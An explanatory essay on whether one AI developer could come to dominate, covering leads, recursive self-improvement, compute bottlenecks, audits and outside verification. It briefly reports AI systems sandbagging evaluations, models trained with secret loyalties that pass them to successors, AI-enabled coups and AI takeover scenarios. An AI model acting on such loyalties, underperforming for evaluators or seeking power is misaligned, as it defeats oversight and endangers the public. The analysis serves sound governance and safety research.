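# One dominant AI developer or several rivals, and what outside verification can do in each case

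## The two futures and what counts as outside verification

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra observed on the blog *Planned Obsolescence* that three of them, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google, had stayed within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. Nobody knows whether that will last. Companies and states may remain rivals of similar strength, or one of them may pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter much.

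Whether one AI developer dominates or several compete affects how well outsiders can check what a developer is doing. Cotra points out that inspectors increasingly need AI themselves. Developers already use it to find and patch the software flaws that AI can discover, and financial auditors may come to need it to catch fraud that AI makes faster and subtler. While several companies have good systems, an inspector can use one company's system to examine another's. If one system becomes far stronger than the rest, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", because the inspector's only other choice would be a much weaker tool.

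### Degrees of dominance

In a *winner-take-most outcome*, one party holds most of the world's usable AI capability, though weaker rivals may survive. In a *multipolar outcome*, several independent parties hold comparable capability and none can override the others. Most plausible situations lie somewhere between, so it helps to treat the two outcomes as ends of a scale.

Two measures help to place a situation between the two futures. A *lead* is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A *capability gap* is the difference between what the leader's and the follower's systems can do at the same moment. *Research acceleration*, the speed-up of AI development from using AI to do it, increases the progress made each month, so a follower who stays exactly three months behind can still face a widening capability gap.

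The number of competitors is a poor guide to where a market falls on the scale. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) sorts possible AI markets by whether models become interchangeable and by how much capital a newcomer needs. If models become interchangeable but stay expensive to build, a few giant firms sell much the same product, as oil companies do. Such a market is concentrated, but no firm is far ahead.

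A balance between rival developers today also does not guarantee balance in the future. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, distinguishes two scenarios. In the multipolar scenario, one AI could technically take over, but treaties or the interplay of rivals prevent it. In the "ecosystem" scenario, AI performance hits a limit before any system gets that strong. Both would look like healthy competition from outside, but only in the multipolar scenario could a broken treaty or a shift in relative power produce a single winner.

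Outsiders may also misjudge where the world stands today, because a developer can keep its best work to itself, and a ranking of public products would miss that work. An *internal model* is a system that a developer uses but has not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic spent much of 2026 building internal models, and these, rather than its products on sale, sped up its research.

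### Market share, lead and power

People who talk about a company or country "winning" AI conflate its market share, its lead in capability and its power over others. It can have any one of these without the other two.

Heather West, who leads the geotechnology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says in GZERO's *What is the “AI race” anyway?* that China is winning the contest to spread its models around the world but remains four to eight months behind the American frontier. This spread gives Chinese developers only a weak hold over their users, because many choose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. West says this secure access is part of the models' appeal.

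An unreleased model can give a developer a lead and nothing else. If one of Anthropic's internal models was the strongest in the world in the autumn of 2026, nobody outside the company could have confirmed it. The model had no buyers and therefore no market share, and Anthropic still depended on its suppliers and had to obey the law.

The United States government sells no leading model but still has power. West reports that some people hesitate to rely on American models for fear that Washington will suddenly impose export controls. A company can also have commercial power without having the best model. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) argues that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon increasingly hold this power, because they control the data centres and the customer relationships and can profit whichever model a business picks. That is one columnist's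 reading, and Alphabet, which owns Google, also builds frontier models, but commercial power is still distinct from having the best model.

Market share also depends on what is measured, and it can change quickly. Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that ChatGPT remains the most popular chatbot, but that Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to reach $53bn in 2026, while OpenAI expects $35bn for itself. The two firms account for sales through cloud partners differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was nearly triple Anthropic's.

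These distinctions affect what a check can show. A competition authority can estimate share from sales figures. A technical evaluator can estimate a lead, provided the developer gives access to its strongest model. Power is harder to estimate because it depends on what everyone else could do in response, so it can't be determined by testing the model alone.

### Who might dominate

The dominant party could be a company, but need not be. Cotra describes police and armed forces coming to depend on one firm's AI, or the firm not selling its best system and using it to develop weapons.

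A state could aim for the same position. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a strategy in which a US national project automates AI development, then the development of other technologies, until it has enough military advantage to effectively take over the world. It advises against this strategy, partly because advanced AI systems will likely have goals of their own. If they do, an AI system might end up in charge. The AI Safety Book's textbook page *What is an AI singleton?* lists a monopoly over AI development and a fast rise in capability among the factors that would make this more likely.

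The last candidate is a small group inside a developer. Someone with enough control over training could give a model a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Cotra worries about AI that obeys a chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command, and compares a government running on such systems to one staffed by double agents.

An inspector's position differs in each case. Managers who fear that their own AI has gone wrong are useful allies. But if the managers may have tampered with the AI themselves, their account of how they trained it is worth little until someone else confirms it. An AI system may deliberately perform badly when evaluators test it, and a state can refuse to let inspectors in.

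### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

Two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom describe the far end of the scale. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one "decision-making agency at the highest level", which no outside power can overrule. This agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

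Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a moral code that enforces itself once enough people follow it. A singleton may contain many groups with different goals, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so quietly that its inhabitants would hardly notice it. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

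A singleton is therefore not the same as a small group capturing the future. Bostrom (2017) makes this point explicitly, since many people's wishes could shape what a singleton does. A winner-take-most outcome may also fall well short of a singleton. A company with most of the world's AI capability is not a singleton if its country's courts can still break it up.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined it as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination", as quoted by Takahashi. Takahashi's stricter definition requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The advantage is a capacity that its holder may leave unused, whereas a singleton is a political arrangement already in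 place. A singleton could also arise by treaty, without anyone having had such an advantage.

History gives uncertain guidance on how large the superiority would have to be. Readers of the book debated historical cases in an online reading group, in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One suggested that the United States might have dominated the world in its first year with atomic bombs if it had attacked Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world that way, a small group within it would have struggled to do so. The readers also disagreed about the Spanish conquests in America, where a few hundred men defeated empires, but with help from disease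 and many local allies.

Current arguments about whether superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage focus on nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that military advantage is always relative, and that superintelligence would be decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) denies that becoming superintelligent first amounts to decisive power. Takahashi argues that predicting an opponent gets so much harder with each added variable that large increases in computing power produce only small gains in foresight. On this view, the leader would need orders of magnitude more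 computing power than anyone else. The disagreement is unresolved, and even an evaluator who measured a system's abilities perfectly would not know whether they were decisive, because that depends on other people's defences.

### Kinds of checking

*Outside verification* here means that people a developer does not control check its claims or conduct, using evidence it did not hand-pick. An honest professor who reads only documents the company chose has verified very little. The company's own safety staff may see everything, but they answer to the company.

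People use several words for such checking interchangeably. An *evaluation* tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. Developers run many evaluations on their own systems, and those do not count as outside verification. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

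An *audit* checks a developer's systems and practices against a stated standard or the developer's own claims. It covers more than the model, because a model used only inside the company can still do harm, and because no test of a model will reveal the risks of theft, careless decisions and weak internal rules. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

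An audit describes a company on one date, and the company may change its models a week later. One answer is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside reviewer who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems. Anthropic committed to admitting such reviewers in 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), distinguished them from the one-off review the company had earlier arranged with METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks.

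An incident investigation traces the causes of something that has already gone wrong. METR published one in August 2026 on how AI agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Evasion is harder when investigators have a specific event to explain, but they can't prevent the damage it has already caused.

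*Transparency* means that the developer itself publishes information, which outsiders may or may not be able to check. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 is an example. METR compared it with a private version and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone could not have tested that judgement. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not solve the problem, since some details ought to stay secret and many need an expert to interpret them.

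Verifying an agreement between parties is another distinct task. If several developers promised to slow down together, as Anthropic's chief executive urged in 2026, each would want proof that the others had kept their word. Inspectors would look for a breach of one specific promise, such as a limit on the computing power used for training, and might not need to judge whether anyone's AI was safe.

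### What any check needs

All these forms of verification depend on access, competence, independence and someone able to act on the result.

Access means that outside verifiers can see whatever they need to answer their question. Brundage and colleagues say this can include a model's internal workings, its training process, how computing power is divided between projects, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. Customers who test the public product see none of this, and they may never use the developer's strongest system.

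Competence covers expertise in AI, security and running organisations, as well as tools. Cotra's problem arises again with the tools, because reviewers can study an AI system somewhat stronger than their own instruments, but nobody has shown how much stronger the system can be.

Independence depends partly on money and partly on who controls the final text. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. A *redaction right* is a developer's contractual power to remove material from an outsider's published report. Anthropic held one over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions.

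*Leverage* is the power to make a developer change course after a bad finding. Regulators, courts, boards of directors, and customers who can switch suppliers may have it. Whether a developer will act on a bad finding also depends on its *slack*, the time it can spend on safety without losing its place to a rival. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build after the rest of an AI system works. In a close race, a team that stops to build it may lose the lead to a less careful competitor, so even a developer that accepts the reviewers' verdict has a strong reason to press on. A dominant developer could take the six months. But its customers would have no comparable supplier, and if the police and the army already ran on its AI, the officials who ought to order the pause would depend on the company.

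## How a small lead could turn into dominance

No developer dominates AI today. The best-known argument that one soon could starts from a modest advantage, such as finishing a strong model a few months before anyone else, and holds that AI research itself would enlarge it. The argument has five premises:

1. One developer is ahead.
2. Its AI speeds up its own AI research.
3. Each gain makes the next one come sooner, even though new ideas get harder to find.
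4. Rivals cannot copy the leader's advances fast enough to keep up.
5. The resulting capability gap gives the leader power over everyone else.

The statistician I. J. Good made the core of this argument in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and disagree with him. They argue that even if machines did all the research, progress could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, or if some other input ran short.

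### A three-month lead at three speeds

Suppose a follower does everything the leader did, three months later. The capability gap between them is then the progress the leader made in the last three months. At the normal speed of research, that is three months of ordinary progress. If the leader's research runs 1.9 times as fast, the gap is 3 × 1.9 = 5.7 months of ordinary progress. At ten times the normal speed it is 30 months, although the follower is still three months behind on the calendar.

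The tenfold pace is hypothetical. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express.

Benchmark scores give a sense of how large these gaps are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, or 3.5 points every three months.

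| Speed of research | Calendar lead | Gap in months of ordinary progress | Gap in index points | Released models about that far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months | 3 | 3.5 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 |
| 1.9 times | 3 months | 5.7 | 6.7 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 |
| 10 times | 3 months | 30 | 35 | GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro |

At the tenfold pace, a follower three months behind would have the equivalent of a three-year-old model. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and its GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026. This conversion assumes that a point on the index means the same at every level, which nobody has shown.

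A gap like this takes time to open. If the leader's research suddenly ran ten times as fast, the follower would still be three months behind on the first day, measured at the ordinary pace of research. Over the next three months the leader would make 30 months' worth of progress and the follower three, widening the gap to 30 months. Outsiders who learned of the speed-up at the start would have those three months to respond.

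The calculations also assume that the follower later gets the same speed-up. If it never does, the lead in calendar time grows too. If a leader three months ahead moves at 1.9 times the normal speed for a year while its rival continues at the normal speed, the leader makes 22.8 months of ordinary progress and the rival makes 12. The rival therefore ends the year 13.8 months behind.

### Who is ahead, and for how long

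GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Those figures include changes in which a company replaces its own leading model. In Epoch's list of record holders, OpenAI's o1 follows its o1-mini, and its o3-pro later follows its o3. A company may therefore stay ahead for longer than seven weeks at a time. The index also covers only models that Epoch can test or find scores for. That leaves out the three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

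Developers of open-weight models are further back. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 their models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so open models have not been closing the gap. The lag is longer on hacking and other cyber tasks, where the best open models in October 2026 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

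The gap between the United States and China has been wider. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every model that set a new high on the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Followers can look closer when the gap is measured in months rather than points. Epoch compares the 8-point gap between open and closed models to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Yet open models lag by only four months on average. Scores at the frontier jump with each release, so the size of the lead depends on when and how it is measured.

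Some company is always ahead, but none has recently held a long lead that the public can see. However, the argument that a small lead could turn into dominance requires only a short lead at the right moment. If research sped up sharply next month, whichever company was ahead would benefit, even if it had taken the lead only a week earlier.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Developers say that AI already helps them a great deal. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed the evidence in spring 2026. In February, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For its successor, Mythos, the average estimate was four times. Todd doubted these figures because the survey was informal and METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt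 of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times.

Even a real gain in labour productivity speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain raises the overall pace to about 1.2 times its previous level. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain would less than double it.

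Both estimates roughly fit a rule in which the overall pace rises as a fixed power of labour productivity. Todd's figures imply a power of about 0.4, since 1.6 to the power of 0.4 is roughly 1.2. A fourfold productivity gain would then make the overall pace 1.7 times as fast, and a tenfold pace would require a gain of about 300-fold. No developer will get a gain that large from quicker assistants for its present staff. It might get one by running huge numbers of AI researchers that work without human help, but only if they do not all end up waiting for the same computers.

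In a later review, METR attributed most of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI, though with much uncertainty. The public index shows no such speed-up at the frontier as a whole. The two findings may differ partly because METR saw unreleased models and used Anthropic's own version of the index. Todd's best guess is that this version gives more weight to coding and to agentic tasks, which are long tasks a model does by itself. Mythos was about on trend on Epoch's index but represented six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's. Anthropic had also been behind on the public index, so part of its fast improvement could be catching up.

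These doubts are about how much AI speeds up AI research. Few people who study the question now deny that it does so to some degree, and by METR's figures a three-month lead already gives nearly twice the advantage it once did.

### The returns parameter r

A steady 1.9-fold pace would widen the gaps between developers once, and then they would stop growing. A small lead could become an enormous one only if progress kept accelerating. That depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than the effort needed for each further improvement grows.

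In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, examined what would happen if AI did all the research and the stock of chips stayed fixed, so that every gain came from better software. Their key quantity, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

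The reason is easiest to see in a standard economic model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues also start from. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and let R be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and r is λ ÷ β. If AI does the research, doubling software efficiency (A) lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort (R) rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A then becomes proportional to A^(λ − β), so it increases as A increases if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1.

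Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast (λ = 1). With r at 0.7, the next three doublings take about 8, 11 and 15 months, so progress slows. With r at 1.2, they take 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months. With r at 2, they take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and the model predicts infinitely many doublings within two years. Real software couldn't do that because every program has some limit to its efficiency, so the model can only describe progress before it nears such limits.

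Eth and Davidson leaned towards a value somewhat above 1, with wide uncertainty. In follow-up work, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a middle guess of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would soon fade at the bottom of that range and explode abruptly at the top.

The range is about as wide in newer data. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They collect estimates that software efficiency at leading companies grows by a factor of 3, 3.5 or 10 a year, depending on the method and on which parts of development it covers. Staff numbers at those companies have grown by a factor of two to three a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. If research effort triples each year, the three efficiency estimates give an r of 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1. They also cite an estimate that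 efficiency in the initial training of large models grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, which gives an r of 0.8.

An r above 1 would not be enough today for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, because people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product exceeds 1. They estimate that this requires each extra point on Epoch's index to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and that the gain per point since coding agents arrived has been roughly 9%.

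The frontier gains 14 points in a year. Compounded over that gain, a return of 9% per point multiplies research productivity by about 3.3, and a return of 15% by about 7. The feedback therefore appears to be real but too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues warn that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also find that the return has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

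### The computing-power objection

Eth and Davidson's scenario assumes a fixed number of chips, and critics say that limit would stop it. A researcher with a new idea has to test it, often by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of models. A million AI researchers might produce many ideas but have to wait for the same computers to test them.

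Economists express the disagreement as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. If σ is close to zero, extra researchers without extra chips add almost nothing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimated σ from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, computing power and labour were strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, σ was near zero. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

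People could also become the bottleneck. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would run only ten times as fast, however good the AI became at its share. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two benefits of better AI: it gets more research out of each chip, and it takes over tasks that only people could do before. The second matters because the tasks that still need people limit the overall speed of research. By design, the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it does not address the main objection.

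Progress might also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe two processes that both use computing power, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount at first and AI cuts one's use a hundredfold, the total falls by only about half, and further work on that process would save very little. Some parts of the software also have a limit on how much they can improve. Code that already uses chips at 50% of their theoretical speed can at most double its efficiency.

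METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a serious shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR changed its understanding of the possible bottlenecks several times during the review and was not confident in this conclusion.

One party could still win even if the computing-power objection is right. If chips limit progress, whoever owns the most chips progresses fastest, and rivals cannot copy a data centre as they might copy an idea. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the United States held about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters by performance in May 2025, and China 15%. Dominance gained this way would be slower and more visible, and outsiders could follow it by counting chips and power stations.

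### Copying, hiring and theft

Followers can stay close without making every discovery themselves. They can read published research, study a rival's products, hire its staff or steal from it. At today's pace, these routes keep several companies within months of one another. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic's annual revenue above $65bn.

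One way to copy a stronger model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the stronger one's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a leader can prevent it by keeping its best system in-house. This also keeps rivals from using that system in their own research.

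Staff know things that no product reveals, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's closest rivals. But hiring takes months, and a new recruit can pass on only what they knew when they left their old job. If AI agents come to do most of the research, each employee will also know a smaller part of it.

Theft can be a faster way to catch up. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with companies in China. A rival that stole a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would close the capability gap at once. It would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, and it would fall behind again unless it could also repeat the research that produced the model.

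The leader's faster pace leaves less time for all of these. To stay no more than three months of ordinary progress behind, a follower must cut its lag to about seven weeks if the leader moves at 1.9 times the normal speed, and to nine days if the leader moves at ten times the normal speed. Nine days is too short to recruit a research team or train a large model. At ten times the normal speed, the four-month lag of open models would equal 40 months of ordinary progress.

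Leading developers also try to slow the spread of what they know. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the company's redactions to METR's review partly by arguing that publishing the causes of its speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat reported. Cotra proposes in Planned Obsolescence requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, which would let rivals study it and work with it too. She notes that a third party would have to check compliance.

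Copying is therefore a strong reason to doubt the argument while progress stays near its current speed. It protects much less once research speeds up sharply, so copying alone cannot rule out dominance.

### How a lead could pay for itself

A developer can also use the revenue from its lead to extend that lead. Better AI attracts customers, whose payments buy chips, which are used to produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a separate feedback loop and say it obviously already operates inside individual companies. It runs more slowly than the software loop because data centres take time to build, but it doesn't depend on AI doing its own research.

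*Neural Network Effects*, the economist Anton Korinek's summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking of his work with Jai Vipra, examines whether such forces would leave a few dominant firms. The main force is cost. When they wrote in 2024, training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while running it cost relatively little. A firm with many customers can spread the training cost over all of them, and can adapt one model to uses from copy-editing to medical diagnosis. Training costs were also growing, because developers had increased the computing power used for leading models about fourfold each year for 15 years.

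A lead may also grow because a popular model generates more data on what people want, which helps its developer improve it and attract more users. Customers who have learned one system or built their software around it may not bother to switch. Korinek and Vipra also warn that the research feedback described above could let one company pull far ahead.

The AI market in October 2024 looked nothing like a monopoly. Fourteen companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on popular benchmarks. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% since that model's release, and some observers thought the leading companies were barely covering their running costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer.

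Easy switching between models can make it harder for a company to turn a small lead into dominance. Cotra calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable". Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. It would have to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

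Low prices today do not guarantee many competitors later. A firm that sells at the cost of running its model never earns back what it spent on training. Firms without rich owners or patient investors may drop out, and the survivors could then raise prices. Price competition and high fixed costs together can therefore lead to the oil-company market that Gahntz describes, even if no firm gains a technical lead.

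### From capability to power

Many sceptics doubt the last premise, which concerns what the leader can do in the wider world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and people adopting those products. A company can improve a model in weeks, but hospitals, banks and armies must still test it, rebuild their procedures around it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. On this view, even if a developer's model were three years ahead of its rivals', most of the economy wouldn't be ready to use it.

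Physical limits also make it harder to turn a lead into dominance. A leader with a better design for a chip or a drone still needs factories, materials, skilled workers and electricity to mass-produce it, and rivals may already have these. Some facts can only be learned by waiting for an experiment to finish. The leader must also obey the laws of the country where its data centres are. Segal describes how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were still using Claude in operations in Iran. The military could punish the company even though it relied on the company's AI.

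Cunningham and colleagues raise a technical version of this doubt, distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. An AI may become very good at making training cheaper without becoming better at running a business or persuading a parliament. Software engineers can check at once whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise on such tasks millions of times. The results of most practical decisions take longer to appear and are harder to judge. A tenfold research pace could therefore produce a much smaller gap in everything else, in which case the 30 months in the table would overstate the leader's advantage.

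Two replies weaken these objections. First, a narrow acceleration would probably include most coding, since programs are easy to check, and an attacker who breaks into computers needs no factory or customers. Open models already lag further behind on cyber tasks than on the general index. Second, the argument does not require the whole economy to adopt AI. Governments might buy it quickly because they fear one another, or, as Cotra suggests, a leading developer might secretly use it to develop weapons.

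Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes mostly from technologies that could not do research or act on their own, and it is unclear how well it applies to AI that can. No company has yet had a lead of 30 ordinary months over its rivals, so nobody has been able to test either side's claims. The sceptics have a good case that the leader could not quickly take over the physical economy, but their case is weaker for hacking, where defenders would have to repair their systems with inferior tools.

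### The weakest premise

On current evidence, the weakest premise is that the speed-up will outrun diminishing returns. It is the only premise for which researchers have published both a threshold and a measurement, and the measured 9% is below the 15% needed. Copying by rivals also weakens the argument today, but it would fail if the acceleration took hold. The doubts about power are serious, but a developer could gain a dangerous advantage in cyber attack without self-sustaining progress reaching the whole economy.

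The premise that is weakest now could become true within a year, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies spend running AI for their own research. Companies also don't regularly publish how fast their software efficiency grows, or what share of technical advances comes from AI. Without those numbers, people outside a company cannot tell whether its figure has risen from 9% to 15%.

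## The dangers and benefits of one dominant party

If the acceleration did take hold and one developer's systems came to outclass everyone else's, the rest of society would have to buy its protection from one supplier. This would be a problem even if the developer did nothing aggressive.

### Buying protection from one supplier

Cotra warns in Planned Obsolescence that people will need AI because their opponents have it, even if they don't like or trust it, just as the police need cars because criminals have them. If AI can produce propaganda that persuades almost anyone of almost anything, people will need AI to filter what reaches them. If drones can hunt down a person anywhere in the world, cities will need AI surveillance and police drones to keep murder rare. Armies will need AI to survive other armies' AI.

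Once one firm is far ahead, a police force that picks the second-best product puts itself at a serious disadvantage. The firm could then take either of the two routes to power that Cotra describes. If it sold its best system to the police and the army, they would depend on a product whose loyalties the firm had set during training. If it kept the system to itself, it could use it to develop weapons that might threaten even the American military.

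A government can test a system it has bought and write conditions into the contract, but it can do neither if a company keeps the system secret. Cotra proposes making firms sell whatever systems they use internally, which would prevent this secrecy. She also proposes training AI to obey the law rather than the company.

Her argument depends on a fast acceleration, as she acknowledges. At the returns Cunningham and colleagues measured, the leader's advantage would stay small enough for buyers to buy from its rivals instead.

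### Taking power without followers

Cotra doesn't explain in detail how a chief executive or a president would turn this dependence into control, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) works through the steps. It begins with the fact that even dictators rely on other people to carry guns, collect taxes and keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. In 1973 two senior American officials resigned rather than obey Richard Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. A third obeyed, but the resignations caused an outcry that badly damaged Nixon.

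Coup plotters have sometimes needed very few active helpers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both coups succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside. In a mature democracy, plotters expect other soldiers to stay loyal and step in, which deters most attempts. Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that could remove that deterrent.

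The most overt danger is a workforce of AI systems that obeys one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, because managers argue that stricter ethical limits would harm productivity. The AI engineers would then give the next model a hidden loyalty if the chief executive asked, since no law forbids it. In another scenario, a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. War threatens, and the army deploys the robots before anyone has decided what they should do if his orders break the law.

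Military robots would also be easier to fool than human soldiers, because they may know only what their operators tell them about current events. A leader with a strong AI adviser could search for a legal argument that the robots accept, even one that human officers would dismiss. Once AI can do everyone's job, strikes would put little pressure on the new ruler, and he would no longer need the allies who helped him take power.

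Elected governments could also slide towards this without a coup. Countries that depend on oil revenue often become less accountable to their citizens, and Davidson and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies. Cheap AI labour would also let a government use legal powers it now lacks the staff to exercise, including powers to watch and prosecute its opponents.

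A secret loyalty is harder to guard against, because the system appears to serve its owner. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading developer. Once the AI that does the company's research is loyal to him, he can tell it to build the same loyalty into the next generation. Each generation then passes the loyalty on, until one of them controls weapons. An army that inspected only the finished weapon would miss the earlier generations, where the loyalty was introduced.

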